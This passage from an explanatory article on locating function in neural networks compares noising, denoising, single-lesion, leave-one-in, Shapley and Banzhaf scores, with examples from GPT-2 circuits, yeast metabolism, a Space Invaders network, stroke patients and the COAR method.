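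To check the labels, they removed either one or two connections into the same component. In AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. In OR gates, removing one did little damage. In ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR result was nearly guaranteed, since noising had already failed to detect those connections. The other two results are better evidence because the labels came from a different measurement.

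The combined method searches for one circuit that does well in both directions. Chen and colleagues compared such circuits with noising-only circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Deleting the combined circuit from the model reduced task performance more, as expected if deleting a noising-only circuit leaves some of the substitutes in place. The combined circuits were also more stable across 30 searches with different random seeds on the naming task. At 5,000 connections, two noising-only circuits differed from each other in more connections than two combined circuits did, by an average of about 510 with EdgePruning, 127 with ACDC and 14.5 with EAP.

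When the researchers kept only the circuit, though, the combined version reproduced the model's behavior about as well as the noising-only version, except with EAP, where noising alone did much worse. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are superior. Their theory predicts the tie, because a circuit that has to keep a behavior going needs every input of an AND gate but only one input of each OR gate, while a circuit whose deletion has to stop the behavior needs every input of an OR gate but only one of each AND gate. Denoising therefore adds the most when the goal is to find all the substitutes, and much less when the goal is to find one working route.

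### How far the two directions disagree

The gap between the two scores is itself a measure of interaction:

[v(N) − v(N ∖ {i})] − [v({i}) − v(∅)]

This is −60 for A, which has substitutes, +40 for D, which needs a partner, and 0 for F. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove the corresponding result for patching in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). The noising effect minus the denoising effect equals the interaction between a component and all the routes from input to output that bypass it. Measuring both directions for n components still takes little compute, with 2n patched runs and two reference runs per prompt pair.

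They then ranked all the attention heads of several language models in both directions. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task where the corrupted prompt changed one word from singular to plural. On the naming task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it used three different names. Correlations were lower in larger models, and the lowest were 0.15 for the naming task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

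The interaction shrinks when the two prompts produce similar activations, and it vanishes when the rest of the network responds linearly. A researcher can make the directions agree by choosing nearly identical prompts, but this can hide components. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, though it ranks one of them second when the corrupted prompt has three different names. Tests on artificial networks can mislead in the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from programs.

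Noising and denoising can rank the same head very differently. In GPT-2 small, denoising a head that copies the right name to the output raised the logit difference (the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one) by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Noising the same head lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. Nine other heads detect that a name occurs twice and pass on its position. Noising ranked all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranked only one of them that high, because their signal has no effect unless later heads act on it.

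Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured every combination of two large groups of heads, the 26 in the known naming circuit and the remaining 118, which amounts to a true leave-one-in test with two components. Patching the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, patching the other heads lowered it by 1.44, and patching all 144 lowered it by 3.68. So the other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by about 1.08 when the circuit is patched. Neither number is a better estimate of the heads' true value, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact.

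### Necessity and sufficiency

Calling a component "necessary" or "sufficient" overstates what one patch shows. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks into three kinds: associations, average effects of an intervention, and what would have happened on one particular input if something had been different. It places activation patching in the second group. A successful patch shows that changing the patched activations shifts the output over the tested prompts, but not that the component is the only one that could do so or that the behavior would fail without it.

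They place necessity in the third group and say that establishing it requires a model of what stays fixed when the component changes. They call testing in both directions a practical step toward closing the gap. Their requirement is perhaps stricter than it has to be for a neural network. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one component off and look at the output, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient without the injury. The researcher still has to specify the lesion value and whether later components may react to the lesion. One run can then establish that a component is necessary on that prompt, but no number of such runs establishes that it is necessary in general.

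| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Noising breaks the behavior | The rest of the network cannot make up for this change | The component does the job alone |
| Noising changes nothing | The rest of the network is enough on these prompts | The component plays no role |
| Denoising restores the behavior | The clean activation is enough in this corrupted run | No other component could do the same, or this one would work with the others off |
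| Denoising changes nothing | The component cannot restore the behavior without help | The behavior does not need the component |

Published claims often go further than this. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Language models did most of the judging, so the share is a rough estimate.

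### What a score of zero means

The usual objection to the single-lesion effect is that it misses redundant parts. In the six-component network, A, B and C each score 0, although the network loses 60 points when all three are removed. The problem also occurs in real systems. Language models have backup heads, and geneticists who delete one yeast gene at a time face the same difficulty.

One can defend the 0 as the correct result of removing A alone. If A alone fails, nothing happens, so an engineer who wants to know whether it is safe to lose A has the answer. The mistake is to conclude from the 0 that A plays no role, or to remove every component that scored 0. Huang makes this point about earlier work in which researchers deleted many attention heads without hurting overall performance. A head that the model can do without may still contribute to a particular task.

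This defends the score but gives up one of its most popular uses in localizing functions, which is to show that a component plays no role. A second round of lesions helps. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures a component's lesion effect in the intact network and again after removing a set of main components. A backup's effect grows, while an irrelevant component's stays small. But the researcher has to remove the right set first. With only A removed, B's lesion effect is still 0 because C is still on.

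A score close to zero also needs to be compared with a relevant reference before it is treated as negligible. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports how noising each block of layers affects R², the share of variation that the model's predictions explain. Noising block 2 removed at most 3.6% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, but it lowered R² from 0.931 to 0.892, a drop equal to 62% of the model's advantage from using more than one kind of data.

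Leave-one-in has the opposite flaw to leave-one-out. It misses components that work only in combination, which is the more serious flaw in deep networks. D and E score 0 because each needs the other. In a deep network, most components need earlier ones to prepare their input and later ones to turn their output into an answer. If performance means accuracy, a network with a single working head will usually do no better than the empty network, so nearly every component scores 0 and the scores cannot rank them. All 12 components in the 100-point example would score 0, even though each is indispensable.

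Leave-one-in becomes informative again when the one unit kept can plausibly do the job alone. This may be true of parallel components in one layer, if the other layers stay on. It can also be true of a whole group of components. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), which studied a model trained on proteins, set everything to zero except a chosen group and checked whether the behavior survived. It kept the attention parts of two layers, then added MLP blocks, and then tested the full proposed circuit. This is leave-one-in with a circuit as the component, and it requires a good guess about which components belong together.

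## The case for the Shapley value as the general measure

Lesioning one component at a time misses components that have substitutes, and leaving only one component intact misses components that need partners. Some researchers conclude that localizing a function requires lesioning many combinations of components and averaging the results. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) proposed the Shapley value as that average in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, and named the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They tested it on a model of the neurons that control a lamprey's swimming and on experiments that switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

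The mathematical argument for the method favors the Shapley value over other averages. Most of the experiments favor only the use of many lesions.

### Four axioms

The mathematical argument starts from four requirements, or axioms. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one score meets all of them:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in performance between the intact network and the empty one.
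- Symmetry: two components that contribute equally to every set of the others get the same score, as A, B and C do in the six-component network.
- Null player: a component that never changes performance, whichever others are working, scores 0.
- Additivity: if the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each component's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

The names vary. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, use "additivity" for the first axiom.

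*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such scores, gives the core of the proof. It starts with an ability worth w points if every component in a group T is working, and nothing otherwise. Components outside T never affect the value, so they score 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they score the same, and because their scores must add up to w, each gets w/|T|. Apart from the constant v(∅), any value function is a sum of such all-or-nothing abilities, one for each group, with w positive, negative or zero. Additivity then fixes every component's score.

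Game theorists call w the group's dividend. In the six-component network, the group of D and E has a dividend of 40, which they split equally, so each gets 20. A, B and C each have a dividend of 60 alone. Each pair of them has a dividend of −60, because the second component adds nothing, and the group of all three has a dividend of 60. A's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of these dividends, 60 − 60/2 − 60/2 + 60/3 = 20.

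All four scores can be written as ways of crediting the same dividends:

| Score | Credit to each member of a group of t components |
|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | The whole dividend |
| Leave-one-in effect | The whole dividend if t is 1, otherwise nothing |
| Banzhaf value | The dividend divided by 2^(t−1) |
| Shapley value | The dividend divided by t |

The Shapley value is the only one of the four scores for which the members' credits always add up to the dividend. The other three meet every axiom except efficiency, so the axiomatic case for preferring the Shapley value depends on efficiency alone.

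Critics have also questioned additivity. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) quotes two game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms, since the sum of two games often has little meaning. For a neural network the sum is usually meaningful, because accuracy on a test set is an average over examples. Additivity guarantees that a component's score on the whole set is the average of its scores on the individual examples.

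Efficiency is harder to defend as a general requirement. *Feature Importance* (2023), which is about the input variables of statistical models, objects that there is no clear reason for importance to add up, especially when variables interact. The same objection applies to components. The effects of lesioning D and E separately do not add up to the effect of lesioning both, so a score that describes lesions does not need to add up either. Requiring efficiency makes sense if the aim is to divide a total.

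An older method aimed instead to find the contributions that best predicted a network's performance after several lesions. Two of Keinan's later co-authors and their colleagues used it in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003). In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005), Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues prefer the Shapley value to such fits because it is based on axioms and gives a unique answer. Uniqueness is a weak reason, since a least-squares fit with a fixed kernel normally has a unique answer too.

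### How the analysis works

Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, describe how to estimate Shapley values by sampling:

1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Start with the intact network and lesion the components one at a time in that order, without restoring any. Measure performance after each lesion.
3. Credit each component with the drop in performance at its turn. The credit is negative if performance rises.
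4. Repeat with new random orders and average each component's credits.
5. Estimate the error of each average, and stop once the errors are small enough.

Removing components one at a time from the intact network gives the same average credits as adding them to an empty one, because every order is as likely as its reverse. The standard error of a component's score is the standard deviation of its credits divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the six-component network, the standard errors are about 2.8 for A and 2.0 for D after 100 orders, and about 0.9 and 0.6 after 1,000. Deutscher and colleagues note that the estimates usually settle sooner for the dominant components and that relative errors are larger for the minor ones, so the bottom of a ranking is the least reliable part.

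They also define a version for researchers who can lesion only a few components at once. It averages over the cases in which at most k components are off, including the one they are scoring. With k = 1 it is the single-lesion effect, and with k = n it is the Shapley value. For A and D it gives:

| Most components off at once (k) | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 36 |
| 3 | 2 | 32 |
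| 4 | 6 | 28 |
| 5 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 |

A and D get equal scores only when the average includes networks in which no other component works. Someone who never expects to lesion more than half of the components would score D far above A.

Doctors cannot choose their patients' lesions, so they have to estimate the effects of combinations of damage they haven't seen. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, studied eight brain regions per hemisphere, which makes 256 possible combinations, but had fewer than 80 stroke patients for each hemisphere. They trained a model to predict a patient's condition from the damage, then calculated Shapley values from its predictions for all 256 combinations. Researchers who study artificial networks don't need such a model, because they can test any combination of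 damage directly.

### Yeast genes

The largest early test, by Deutscher and colleagues, used genes rather than neurons. They worked with a computer model of baker's yeast metabolism that calculates the fastest growth the cell's chemical reactions allow. Knocking out a gene disables the reactions that depend on it. The model has 619 genes, and they ran between 100,000 and a million combinations of knockouts per experiment, enough to remove all the genes one at a time in about 160 to 1,600 different orders.

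Single knockouts identified 131 genes that contribute to growth, and the Shapley analysis identified 215, so single knockouts missed at least 84. But the 101 essential genes, whose loss is lethal even when all the others work, held about 95% of the total contribution, so the extra experiments only slightly changed how credit for overall growth was divided.

The 95% is partly a result of averaging over random orders. If removing any one of the 101 essential genes stops growth, a non-essential gene can get credit only when it is added after all 101. In a random order, the chance of this is 1 in 102 for each non-essential gene. On average, only about five of the 518 non-essential genes come that late, so the essential genes get nearly all the credit for growth that the non-essential genes make possible. Deutscher and colleagues similarly argue that growth requires every building block of the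 cell, so many genes are essential and little credit is left for the rest.

The same arithmetic is a practical argument for the Shapley value over the Banzhaf value. Sampling for the Banzhaf value turns each gene on or off by coin flip, which would leave all 101 essential genes on about once in 2.5 × 10^30 tries, so ordinary sampling would in practice never find a living cell. Sampling for the Shapley value uses random orders, which always pass through nearly intact networks.

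Single knockouts did much worse on narrower functions. The researchers repeated the analysis for 41 subtasks, each producing one building block, such as a particular amino acid. Single knockouts linked 148 genes to at least one subtask, with 970 links in total, while the Shapley analysis linked 341 genes, with more than 2,600 links. In some subtasks, single knockouts found only 20% of the contributing genes, and these accounted for only 40% of the total contribution.

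Deutscher and colleagues report that single-knockout scores for growth had a mean relative error of 45%, but this measure is circular because it treats the Shapley value as the truth. A single-knockout score correctly measures a different quantity. Someone who treated single knockouts as the truth could use the same method to report large errors in the Shapley values.

The counts of genes do not have this problem. A gene can have a nonzero Shapley value only if it changes performance in at least one combination, which is a fact about v. In this model the reverse also holds, because removing reactions never increases the maximum growth, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. But any average that gives some weight to every combination would identify the same genes if measured exactly, and Deutscher and colleagues report qualitatively similar results with other semivalues. The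 counts are therefore good evidence for using multiple lesions, but almost no evidence for the Shapley value in particular.

The researchers also checked the links against known biochemistry. They grouped the 41 subtasks by which genes were involved in each, ignoring how much each gene contributed. The links from multiple knockouts put the amino acids in one group and the pyrimidines, a class of DNA and RNA building blocks, in another, but the links from single knockouts did not.

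Laboratory experiments suggest that real yeast also has this redundancy. Deutscher and colleagues cite a test of some 600,000 pairs of yeast genes, which found about 4,000 pairs where losing both genes kills the cell. These pairs involved about 1,000 genes, and the cell can survive losing nearly any one of them alone.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned a small artificial network, with 19 neurons and 51 connections, that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm chose its structure, so the researchers did not design in advance the answer that the lesions were meant to find. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

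They lesioned every neuron and every connection on its own, with 512 trials of 16 games each. They then estimated Shapley values for the neurons and for the connections from 1,000 random orders each. This sampled about 70,000 different combinations of lesions, out of a possible 524,288 for the neurons and about 2 × 10^15 for the connections.

The single lesions gave a puzzling result. Removing neuron 0 did almost no harm, although this also removed all 11 of its connections. But removing just one of these, a connection from neuron 0 back to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion of a connection. The Shapley values put neuron 0 first among the neurons. They also gave a large negative score to the connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0, whose removal alone had made no particular difference. (Negative numbers label the network's inputs.)

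The researchers then recorded the neurons' activity to find out why. Neuron 0 represents the action "do nothing". Neuron −4 excites it, and neuron 0's connection to itself inhibits it. Without that self-connection, the network selects "do nothing" over the other actions and the player stands still. If the input from neuron −4 is also removed, nothing activates neuron 0 and the player moves again. The second lesion therefore repairs the damage from the first, which neurologists call a paradoxical lesion effect and have observed in cats and people.

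To find such pairs, Fakhar and Hilgetag used an interaction measure developed by Keinan's group. It is the Shapley value of two components combined into one, minus the Shapley value that each has when the other is off. In the six-component network, this gives 30 − 30 − 30 = −30 for A and B, which can replace each other, and 40 − 0 − 0 = +40 for D and E, which work only together. In the Space Invaders network, the self-connection and the input from neuron −4 had the strongest positive interaction of any pair of connections.

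The recordings are the best evidence in the study because they explain the scores of the two connections without assuming that the Shapley value is correct. They explain less about neuron 0. Lesioning the whole neuron always removes the self-connection and the input together, so it can't freeze the player by removing one without the other. This explains why lesioning neuron 0 alone is harmless, but not why neuron 0 ranks first among the neurons.

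Fakhar and Hilgetag go further and call the single-lesion results biased, which again treats the Shapley value as the standard. They also found that the single lesions that hurt performance most tended to change the correlations between neurons' activity most, while Shapley values were unrelated to these changes. In their view, this makes the single-lesion ranking seem more trustworthy than it is. The agreement is unsurprising, because the performance loss and the changes in correlation were measured in the same lesioned networks, and it is not evidence against either score.

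A Shapley value of 80 can be read as a 23% share of the 337 points only if the network scores zero with every part switched off. If it still scores some points by luck, the shares should be calculated from 337 minus those points.

### Planted causes

A researcher can avoid circularity by deciding in advance which parts matter and then checking whether each method finds them. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) did this in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, using scans of 581 stroke patients, with each brain divided into 41 areas. They simulated the symptoms by choosing one or two areas as the cause and calculating each patient's performance from the real damage there.

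They compared four methods. The first correlates the damage in each area with performance, and the second compares patients with and without damage to an area. The third trains a model to predict performance from all the areas and measures how much its errors grow without one of them. The fourth uses a similar model to estimate Shapley values. This table gives the percentage of areas that each method classified correctly as involved or not:

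| Planted cause | Correlation | Group comparison | Prediction without one area | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, intact or damaged | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| Two areas, both needed | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Two areas, either one enough | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Two areas, product of how intact they are | 19 | 33 | 53 | 59 |
| Two areas, average of how intact they are | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |

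The Shapley value clearly beats the two simple methods, and this time the comparison doesn't assume that it is right. But the simple methods don't isolate the effect of a single lesion. A stroke usually damages several neighboring areas that share a blood supply, so an area with no role can seem to matter because its neighbor is the cause. Switching off one area at a time would identify the right area in the first row and both areas in every other row except the third, where each area can replace the other and both single-lesion effects are zero. Only the third row is therefore relevant to the choice between single lesions and Shapley values in artificial networks.

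The table also gives little reason to prefer the Shapley value to other methods that consider all areas together, since leaving one area out of a prediction model did about as well. In the last row, the planted cause is additive, so exact versions of all four component scores would agree. The 64% in that row must therefore come from the prediction model and the limited data, rather than the choice of score. This result is less bad than it sounds, because the areas with no role received only 19% of the total credit.

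Zavaglia and colleagues gave the two more complex methods one advantage in the comparison by training each in two or three ways and reporting whichever gave the highest accuracy. A researcher can do this only if they already know the correct answer.

Sperber and Umarova (2024) argue in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, a commentary on the study, that planting only one or two causes makes the task too easy. They tested a different method on 100 random subsamples of 120 patients, drawn from a group of 180. This method also considers all areas together but searches for a small set of causes. It was nearly perfect with one planted cause, but for the patients' real problems of attention and visual construction, the selected areas varied drastically between subsamples.

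They blame part of this on strokes that damage the same areas together, which prevents any statistical method from isolating the cause. Artificial networks don't have this problem because a researcher can choose lesions at random. Their point about few causes does apply to artificial networks, since a behavior in a language model may depend on hundreds of components.

Planting causes in a network lets us test whether a score detects the right components, but not whether it gives them the right amounts. In the six-component network, we know every value of v, but whether A should get 20 points (its Shapley value) or 15 (its Banzhaf value) still depends on what the score is for.

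### Larger networks and larger outputs

Dixit and colleagues, who estimated Shapley values for the experts in Mixtral, extended the method to outputs that consist of many numbers. An image generator, for example, produces thousands of pixels, and a single performance score doesn't show which component affects which part of the picture. They therefore calculate Shapley Modes, which are maps of each component's contribution to every part of the output. By the efficiency property, the maps of all components add up, pixel by pixel, to the difference between the intact network's picture and the empty network's.

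The maps need no extra lesions, because each lesioned network already produces a whole image. Applications to an image generator with 1,987 filters and to Mixtral show that the method is feasible at this scale, but they don't test its accuracy, since nobody knows the true contributions in either model.

### A share is not an effect

*Feature Importance* questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also objects that the size of a Shapley value corresponds to nothing tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance. In the six-component network, A and D tie at 20, but switching either of them on or off never changes performance by 20 points. An engineer who used the tied scores to predict the effects of lesions would be wrong about both components, since removing A from the intact network is harmless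 and removing D lowers performance by 40 points.

A defender can reply that the Shapley value gives each part's share of a total, which is sometimes what people need. Suppose someone wants to know how much of the network's 90 points comes from each of its parts. Shapley values give 60 to A, B and C together, 40 to D and E together, and −10 to F, which matches how the network works. Single-lesion effects give 0, 80 and −10. These sum to 70, so D and E would account for 114% of that sum, and the largest ability would not be attributed to any part.

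Shares also let researchers compare how widely different functions are spread. Kaufman and colleagues reanalyzed experiments in which researchers destroyed pairs of a small worm's sensory neurons with lasers, then tested whether it could still find four attractive chemicals. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of intact and destroyed pairs among the eight studied, so they used a model to predict the rest. One pair had the largest share for all four chemicals, as the original researchers had concluded, but the contributions for serotonin were spread more evenly over the neurons than for the other three. Another pair had a negative share, which fits later evidence that these neurons help the worm avoid toxic chemicals. Dixit and colleagues likewise use Shapley values to calculate an index of how distributed a network's computation is.

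Such comparisons cannot distinguish redundant components from jointly necessary ones. If the 60 points required A, B and C all to be working, instead of any one of them, each would still have a Shapley value of 20. Yet the network can lose any two of the three components without harm when they are redundant, and cannot lose even one when all are necessary. The pairwise interaction measure does distinguish the two cases, with −30 for each pair of redundant components and +30 for each pair of necessary ones.

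The shares also depend on the choice of components. Suppose a researcher splits D into two components, both of which must work along with E for the network to score the 40 points. Each of the three then gets 13.3, so the two halves of D total 26.7 instead of 20, although the network has not changed. A study that counts neurons can therefore divide a function differently from one that counts attention heads. The effect of removing all of D from the intact network is 40 points whether or not D is split.

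## The case for Banzhaf values and the effect of several lesions at once

Splitting D in two raises its total Shapley value but leaves its total Banzhaf value unchanged. Each half adds 40 points only when the other half and E are both on. Coin flips turn both on a quarter of the time, so each half scores 10, and their total is still D's old value of 20. Supporters of the Banzhaf value can also cite its accuracy as an additive forecast when every set of working components is equally likely, and the robustness of its ranking to errors in v. All of these advantages come from giving every set the same weight.

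### Merging two components

The total stays the same whenever you merge two components into one, in any network. Take components i and j, and let S be the set of other components that are working. Component j is on half the time, so i's average contribution is

½ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + ½ [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})]

The formula for component j's average contribution is the same with i and j exchanged. When you add the two contributions, v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S ∪ {j}) cancel and leave v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S), the effect of switching on both components at once. They cancel only because each component's contribution has the same weight whether the other is on or off, which is true only at a lesion rate of one half.

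The sum of two Banzhaf values is therefore exactly the average drop in performance from removing both components when a coin flip decides whether each other component is on or off. For A and B the sum is 30, because removing both lowers performance by 60 points when C is off and by nothing when C is on. Removing both from the intact network has no effect, because C is on there.

The property holds for two components but not for three. The Banzhaf values of A, B and C add up to 45, while a single component made of all three would have a value of 60. Merging or splitting components also changes the scores of others. Splitting D in two lowers E's Banzhaf value from 20 to 10, because E now has an effect only when both halves of D are present. The network still depends equally on D and E, but the values of D's halves now add up to twice E's value.

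### Errors in v

Wang and Jia studied how errors in v affect a ranking. They scored training examples, so their v(S) is the accuracy of a network trained on the examples in S. This accuracy varies between runs because training involves random choices. When they repeated the scoring with five random seeds, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leaving out single examples, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

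They also proved a theorem that explains part of this difference. For each set S of the other components, component i's advantage over component j is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}). The pair is τ-distinguishable if i's average advantage over all sets of the same size is at least τ at every size. A score's safety margin is the smallest total error in v that could reverse or tie the order of some τ-distinguishable pair, where total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all 2^n sets.

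For any semivalue, the difference between two components' scores is a weighted average of these gaps. The single-lesion effect uses only the gap where S contains all the other components, so changing two values of v is enough to reverse the components' order. The Banzhaf value weights every gap equally, so the smallest change that reverses the order is a slight change to half of all the values of v. The Shapley value gives extra weight to very small and very large sets, so errors in those few sets do more harm. Worst-case errors fall where the weights are largest, so equal weights protect best against them.

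If the safety margin of the single-lesion effect is 1, the margin of the Banzhaf value is 2^(n/2 − 1), and no semivalue has a larger one. The margin of the Shapley value is

(n − 1) / √[Σ 1/C(n−2, k)], summed over k from 0 to n − 2

With six components, the Shapley margin is about 3.1 and the Banzhaf margin is 4. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, they are about 101 and 2 × 10^21.

That last number overstates the advantage of Banzhaf values, which depends on how you measure error. If each value of v can instead be wrong by less than τ/2, always in the worst direction, then each gap and any weighted average of gaps change by less than τ. Every semivalue therefore keeps distinguishable pairs in the right order, so by this measure Banzhaf values are no safer than single-lesion effects.

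Banzhaf values have an advantage when measurement errors are independent and so partly cancel out. Suppose a researcher can make a fixed number of measurements of v, each with an independent error of the same typical size, and wants to compare two of 144 heads. If the measurements are divided among single lesions, each head gets 1/144 of them. If the researcher lesions random sets of heads instead, every measurement helps to score every head. The measurement error in the difference between two heads' scores is then about six times smaller, ignoring the extra error from drawing the sets at random.

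Most of the noise that Wang and Jia studied is absent for components of a trained network, because nobody retrains the network after a lesion. With fixed lesion values and test questions, v(S) is usually the same every time. The main uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test. This affects all the sets in similar ways, so averaging over sets removes less of it.

The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons on which the scores disagree. If i has an advantage over j at every set size, every semivalue ranks i above j when v contains no errors. A and F are distinguishable in this way, with τ = 10. A and D, the pair that the four scores rank differently, are not distinguishable because A adds more to small sets and D adds more to large ones.

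In practice, the gains were smaller than one would expect from the rank correlations. Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabeled training examples in 13 datasets. Banzhaf values did better than Shapley values on eight datasets, worse on four and equally well on one. They did better than leave-one-out scores on 12 of the 13. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their guarantee is for the worst case and allows any errors, even ones chosen by an adversary.

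### Estimating Banzhaf values

The simplest estimate takes one component at a time, draws random sets of the others, and measures v with and without the component. Wang and Jia found a way to reuse each measurement for every component:

1. Flip a coin for each component to decide whether it works, and measure v.
2. Repeat with new coin flips.
3. For each component, take the average of v over the sets that contain it and subtract the average over the sets that do not.

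The worst-case bound on the number of measurements needed to bring all the scores within a chosen margin of error is about n times lower for this method than for the simple one.

They state that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that allows this kind of reuse, but some others allow it too. If each component is off independently with probability q, the same subtraction gives Mᵢ(q), the expected contribution of component i at lesion rate q, because the states of the other components do not depend on whether i is on. A researcher who plans light lesions can therefore also reuse measurements, although the estimates will be noisier because each component will be off in only a few of the sets. The Shapley value does not allow this reuse, because its weights do not correspond to independent lesions at any single rate.

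Liu and colleagues' method, Kernel Banzhaf, replaces the subtraction with a least-squares fit. It draws random sets and pairs each with its complement, in which every component has the opposite state. It then measures v for every set and complement and fits an additive forecast to all the results. If most of the sets containing D happen to contain A too, subtraction would credit D with some of A's effect, but a fit can separate the two. Using complements also helps, because the interaction between two components depends on whether their states match. This is the same in a set and its complement, so the interaction cancels when the two are compared.

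Liu and colleagues tested the methods on eight datasets with 8 to 241 input features, using 20 measurements per feature. The median squared error, as a share of the squared true values, was at most 0.12% for Kernel Banzhaf, between 0.2% and 1.7% for the simple method, and between 3.7% and 5.5% for subtraction. Subtraction did worst despite its better worst-case bound. For 144 attention heads, 20 measurements per head would require 2,880 lesioned networks. The error could be larger than in these tests, because the guarantee for Kernel Banzhaf weakens as v becomes less additive.

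### Adding up scores in the six-component network

A natural way to predict the effect of several lesions is to add up the scores of the lesioned components. Like the fitted forecasts, these sums can be wrong for the substitutes A, B and C. Lesioning A and B does not reduce performance, as the single-lesion sum predicts, but the leave-one-in, Shapley and Banzhaf sums are 120, 40 and 30. Lesioning all three reduces performance by 60, and only the Shapley sum predicts this correctly. The single-lesion sum is still 0, the leave-one-in sum is 180 and the Banzhaf sum is 45.

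Fixed scores cannot get every such case right. If they correctly predict no loss for A, B or C alone, they must also predict no loss for all three together.

These two lesions are special cases, so it is worth checking every lesion of each size. The next table gives the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual loss:

| Number of components lesioned | Single-lesion sum | Leave-one-in sum | Shapley sum | Banzhaf sum |
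|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 48.3 | 18.3 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 63.9 | 21.3 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 22.4 | 71.1 | 20.5 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 36.9 | 75.7 | 24.8 | 21.1 |

Single-lesion effects best predict the result of one or two lesions, while Banzhaf values best predict the result of three or four. A Banzhaf value is an average over lesions that typically turn off half of the components, and its forecasts are most accurate for lesions of that size.

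### Random lesions in large networks

The main early test of such forecasts on large networks comes from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their method is COAR, short for component attribution via regression. It scores components for one input at a time, such as a single image:

1. Switch off a random 5% or 10% of the components by setting their weights to zero.
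2. Record the margin, which is the network's raw score for the right class minus its highest raw score for a wrong one.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random lesions.
4. Fit an additive forecast to the margins by least squares.

Shah and colleagues then made new random lesions that the fit had not used, and calculated the correlation between the forecast and actual margins. This table gives the average correlation over inputs when the new lesions had the same rate as those in the fit:

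| Network and task | Components | Lesion rate | Lesioned networks in the fit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, photographs (ImageNet) | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, children's stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of weight vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

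On ResNet-50, the best of the four alternatives tested was the sum of single-lesion effects, with a correlation of 0.34. That corresponds to about 12% of the variation in the margin, compared with about 42% for COAR's correlation of 0.65. More compute does not fully explain COAR's advantage. On ImageNet, COAR still did better with a fifth of the data, or 20,000 lesioned networks, while measuring every single-lesion effect takes 22,720.

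The correlation tests only whether a forecast puts lesions of the same size in the right order. A forecast that always predicted twice the actual change would score as well as an exact one. COAR's training data have a similar limitation, because every lesion in the fit removes the same number of components. Adding 1 to every score and subtracting a matching amount from the constant would leave all the forecasts for those lesions unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine how much worse it is to lose 10% of the filters than 5%.

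The forecasts became slightly less accurate for lesions larger than those in the fit. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.74 at a lesion rate of 10% to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. Larger lesions may be harder to predict, so this alone does not show that matching the lesion rate matters. For GPT-2, the correlation was higher at 1% (0.89) than at the 2.5% used in the fit (0.85).

A better test comes from Shah and colleagues, who fitted one set of scores for ResNet-50 at a lesion rate of 5% and another at 10%. The 5% scores gave better forecasts for small lesions, and the 10% scores gave better forecasts for large ones. The least-squares theory predicts this result, because each lesion rate has its own best additive forecast.

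COAR's results therefore support matching the lesion rate, not the Banzhaf value itself. Its scores approximate Mᵢ(q) at rates of 2.5% to 10%, while the Banzhaf value corresponds to 50%, and the comparison included no Banzhaf or Shapley values. The test lesions were also random, so the correlations do not show how well the forecasts work for lesions chosen by score, as when Shah and colleagues use COAR to repair errors.

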